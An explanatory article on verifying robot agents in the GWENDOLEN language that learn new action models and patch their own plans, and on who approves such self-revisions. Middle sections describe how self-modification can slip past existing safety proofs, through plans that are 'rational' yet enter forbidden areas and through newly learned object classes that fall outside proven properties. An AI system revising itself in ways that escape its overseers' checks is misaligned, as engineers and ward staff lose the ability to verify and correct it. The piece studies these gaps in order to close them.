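A changed action is harder to check than a changed number, because it alters which states can follow one another. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues extended the BDI language GWENDOLEN so that an agent can learn what an action now does. The agent logs each action's outcome and compares it with the action's description. When the number of recent failures reaches a threshold, the agent writes a new description based on the failures, giving the most recent ones the most weight. A planner then patches the plans that used the action.

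In their example, a robot patrols numbered waypoints, and an obstacle appears between waypoints 0 and 1. After move(0, 1) takes it to waypoint 3 four times in a row, the robot rewrites the action's description to say that it leads to waypoint 3, and adds move(3, 1) to its plan. In tests with five waypoints, the robot found such a patch more often when it had more alternative routes. When each extra route had a 10 per cent chance of being available, it found a patch in three runs out of ten. When the chance was 50 per cent or more, it succeeded in at least nine.

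Stringer's thesis tested the complete system in three simulated environments. When every action had stopped working as described, agents still completed 99 per cent of their missions on a map with four waypoints and 58 per cent on one with nine. In a hallway where only two actions led to and from the place the robot had to photograph, they completed 8 per cent. Patching a plan took about 0.07 seconds on either map, while replanning the whole library took about 0.9 seconds on the smaller one and 3 seconds on the larger. (The thesis is inconsistent about the unit and sometimes gives it as milliseconds, but it discusses the individual figures in seconds.)

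These are planning times, and the thesis did not evaluate verification. GWENDOLEN's model checker, AJPF, can check a patched plan, but Stringer and colleagues report that it is usually very slow. They and others have suggested several ways to deal with this:

- *Wait for a quiet period.* Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019), in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, designed their system for robots that are regularly inactive, such as a Mars rover that stays still at night to save energy. The rover replaces faulty actions in its plans and model-checks the result before it sets off again.
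- *Check likely repairs in advance.* Stringer proposes verifying a set of repairs for the failures that engineers expect, and choosing from these where possible.
- *Allow any outcome.* Engineers could verify a plan in which some steps have no specified effect, so that any short sequence of actions could replace them. The checker would have to consider many impossible outcomes, and programmers would have to write plans for them.
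- *Find out when no check is needed.* Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, suggest that an agent may not need a full check if a new action achieves some or all of what the failing one did, though they had yet to work out the exact conditions.

The last suggestion needs care, because two plans can achieve the same result in different ways. Cardoso and colleagues call a replacement plan *rational* if it still achieves the old plan's stated results from the same starting conditions, assuming nothing else changes the world. Suppose the courier robot can't use its corridor and finds another route to room 3 through an isolation ward. The new plan is rational, since the parcel still arrives. But if the engineers had proved that the robot never enters the isolation ward, that is no longer true, and they would discover this only by checking the whole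 route.

The checker also needs an accurate model of the changed action. If the new model states that move(0, 1) always leads to waypoint 3, a proof about the patched plan will no longer apply once somebody removes the obstacle. The robot will then arrive at waypoint 1 and try to execute move(3, 1) from the wrong place. Four failures are good evidence that the action can lead to waypoint 3, but not that it always will. A more careful check would allow both outcomes and would probably require a plan for each.

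### When the property is out of date

If an agent adds a new concept to its model, a successful check can be misleading, because the old property may not cover the new hazard. Suppose the courier robot learns to recognise spilled chemicals and adds the predicate spill(x). Its engineers rerun the checker on the property "the robot never hits an obstacle", and it passes, since a spill is not an obstacle. Yet the robot could still drive through a toxic drug and carry it into the next ward on its wheels. The engineers need to write a new property, perhaps that the robot never enters a place with a spill.

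A better model can remove protection. When the courier robot mistook a patient hoist for a bed, it still kept half a metre from the hoist's wheels, because the engineers had proved that it kept that distance from every bed. If the robot learns to tell the two apart and puts hoists in a class called "unknown type 1", the property about beds still holds but no longer applies to hoists. The robot could then pass a hoist at 10 cm without violating any property the engineers had written down.

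Engineers can reduce this risk by writing properties that don't depend on a list of classes. "Stay half a metre from everything the sensors detect" would cover the hoist before and after the robot learned about it, although it might also prevent the robot from passing people in a narrow corridor. This property would not cover the spill if the sensors registered only solid objects. Engineers could also use a program to list every symbol in the new model that appears in none of the properties. The program would flag spill(x) and "unknown type 1", along with many harmless additions. Somebody who knows the hospital would still have to decide what the robot should do about the flagged symbols.

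### Who approves the change

A certificate usually covers a particular version of a system, so a robot that revises itself raises the question of who may approve the new version. One answer is to approve a range of changes in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system that continues to learn in use doesn't need a new conformity assessment for a change that the provider specified in advance and documented for the initial assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly reviews "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them.

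This works well for a changed parameter. The courier's manufacturer could submit the proof for every braking figure between 0.65 and 1.5 m/s², along with the procedure for estimating that figure, and the robot could then adjust its own speed within the approved range. Pre-verified repairs to plans could work the same way. Stringer and colleagues called their proposed framework a "route to certification", but the thesis concedes that it did not fully meet its aim of preserving safety properties while the agent learns and changes its plans.

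Nobody can specify a new concept in advance, so a person has to review it. ISO 21448 already calls for car makers to monitor vehicles after release and reassess the risk if they discover a new hazard. The courier robot could sensibly be allowed to lower its own speed limit at any time, but need an engineer's approval before exceeding the approved range or relying on a new class of object. The ward staff should probably have a say too, since they are more likely than the engineer to know what a spill on their floor might contain.
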